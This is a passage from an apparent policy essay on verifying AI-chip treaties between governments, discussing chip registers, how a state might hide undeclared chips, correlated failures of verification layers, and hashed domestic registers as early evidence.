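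A more careful government would acquire 105,000 chips and declare only 100,000. Every declared chip would be in place, so randomly sampling them could not reveal the other 5,000. If the chips were imported, a joint register might expose the shortfall at once, because the seller would have reported 105,000. If they were made and sold at home, the register probably wouldn't expose it, and other countries would have to rely on estimates of factory output and their own intelligence.

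The register alone would not expose the breach at any step of the original case. But it would give inspectors the 100,000 serial numbers from which to choose their 60, and it would make a missing chip a breach that the government had to explain. The register is useful for these purposes even if nobody trusts it. To conclude that the government had complied, inspectors would have to rely on the gate records, the chip tests, the reruns and the search for other sites.

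### Layers that fail together

One objection is that the six layers may offer much less protection than six independent layers would. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical layers share security problems. Even a well-designed tap or sensor needs trustworthy hardware, firmware and software, and a flaw in a component used in both could defeat both. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore overstate the protection, as it would for satellites, informants and purchasing records.

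Engineers can reduce some of these dependencies. The verifying side could buy equipment from different suppliers and run the same calculation on several machines, so that a flaw in one would make the results differ. These precautions would not help if the government barred inspectors from the site. That could end interviews, equipment checks and chip counts on the same day, though the verifying side would at least know it had happened.

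Negotiators should therefore ask how many separate actions a government would need to defeat the system. In the diversion case, it would have to get the chips past foreign inspectors, keep the missing chips out of the tests and hide the second building from a rival's intelligence service. A single order could not remove all three obstacles. If the government never declared the chips, it would only have to falsify the supply records and hide the building. The objection is strongest against claims about hidden clusters, where many of the six layers would provide little evidence.

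### Would registers delay stronger checks?

Another objection, a political one, is that once governments have exchanged registers, they can announce that verification exists and lose interest in paying for taps or letting in inspectors. A weak system might also create false confidence. Belfield finds it encouraging for AI that nuclear safeguards started small and grew. But the same history supports the objection, because the Additional Protocol came more than 25 years after the model agreement, and only after safeguards had failed in Iraq.

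According to the UN brief, verification would have to begin with self-reporting and records that are hard to alter, because advanced checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Expert estimates for using chip features between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it can't be done.

Scher and Thiergart list several projects that need an early start, including secure processors, mutually trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips. Different people would do most of this work, since a ministry can compile serial numbers while security engineers test taps. But governments might fund only the ministry. A treaty could guard against this by setting an end date for the register-only stage, after which a site without working taps or resident inspectors would no longer count as verified, however accurate its entries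 were. Governments could extend the deadline, but they would have to do so openly.

Registers can also begin under domestic law, before any treaty exists. Belfield's plan starts with national rules and a chip register among allies, and adds international inspection later. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods work for domestic regulation. A government that wants to know who can train dangerous models on its territory has a reason to keep a register, even if no foreign country ever sees it.

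U.S. export enforcement could provide the first tests. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent, government-accredited auditors inspect chips abroad. They estimate that a server network for location checks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, with less than $1 million for the chip software. They expect the experience to help with later AI agreements. But a treaty would also need records of chips inside the United States, which export rules do not supply.

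Early domestic records would have an advantage over later declarations, because a company that reports its chips in 2027 to satisfy a safety or energy law has less reason to lie than one whose government is preparing to cheat on a treaty in 2030. Governments could make any later changes to those records detectable, without revealing the records, by publishing a hash of the whole register every month. If they later signed a treaty, each could open its old registers to the other side, which could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

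That would not prove the original entries were true, since a government could have left out its military chips from the beginning. But the government would still have to explain any chips that were in the 2027 register but missing from its first declaration under the treaty.
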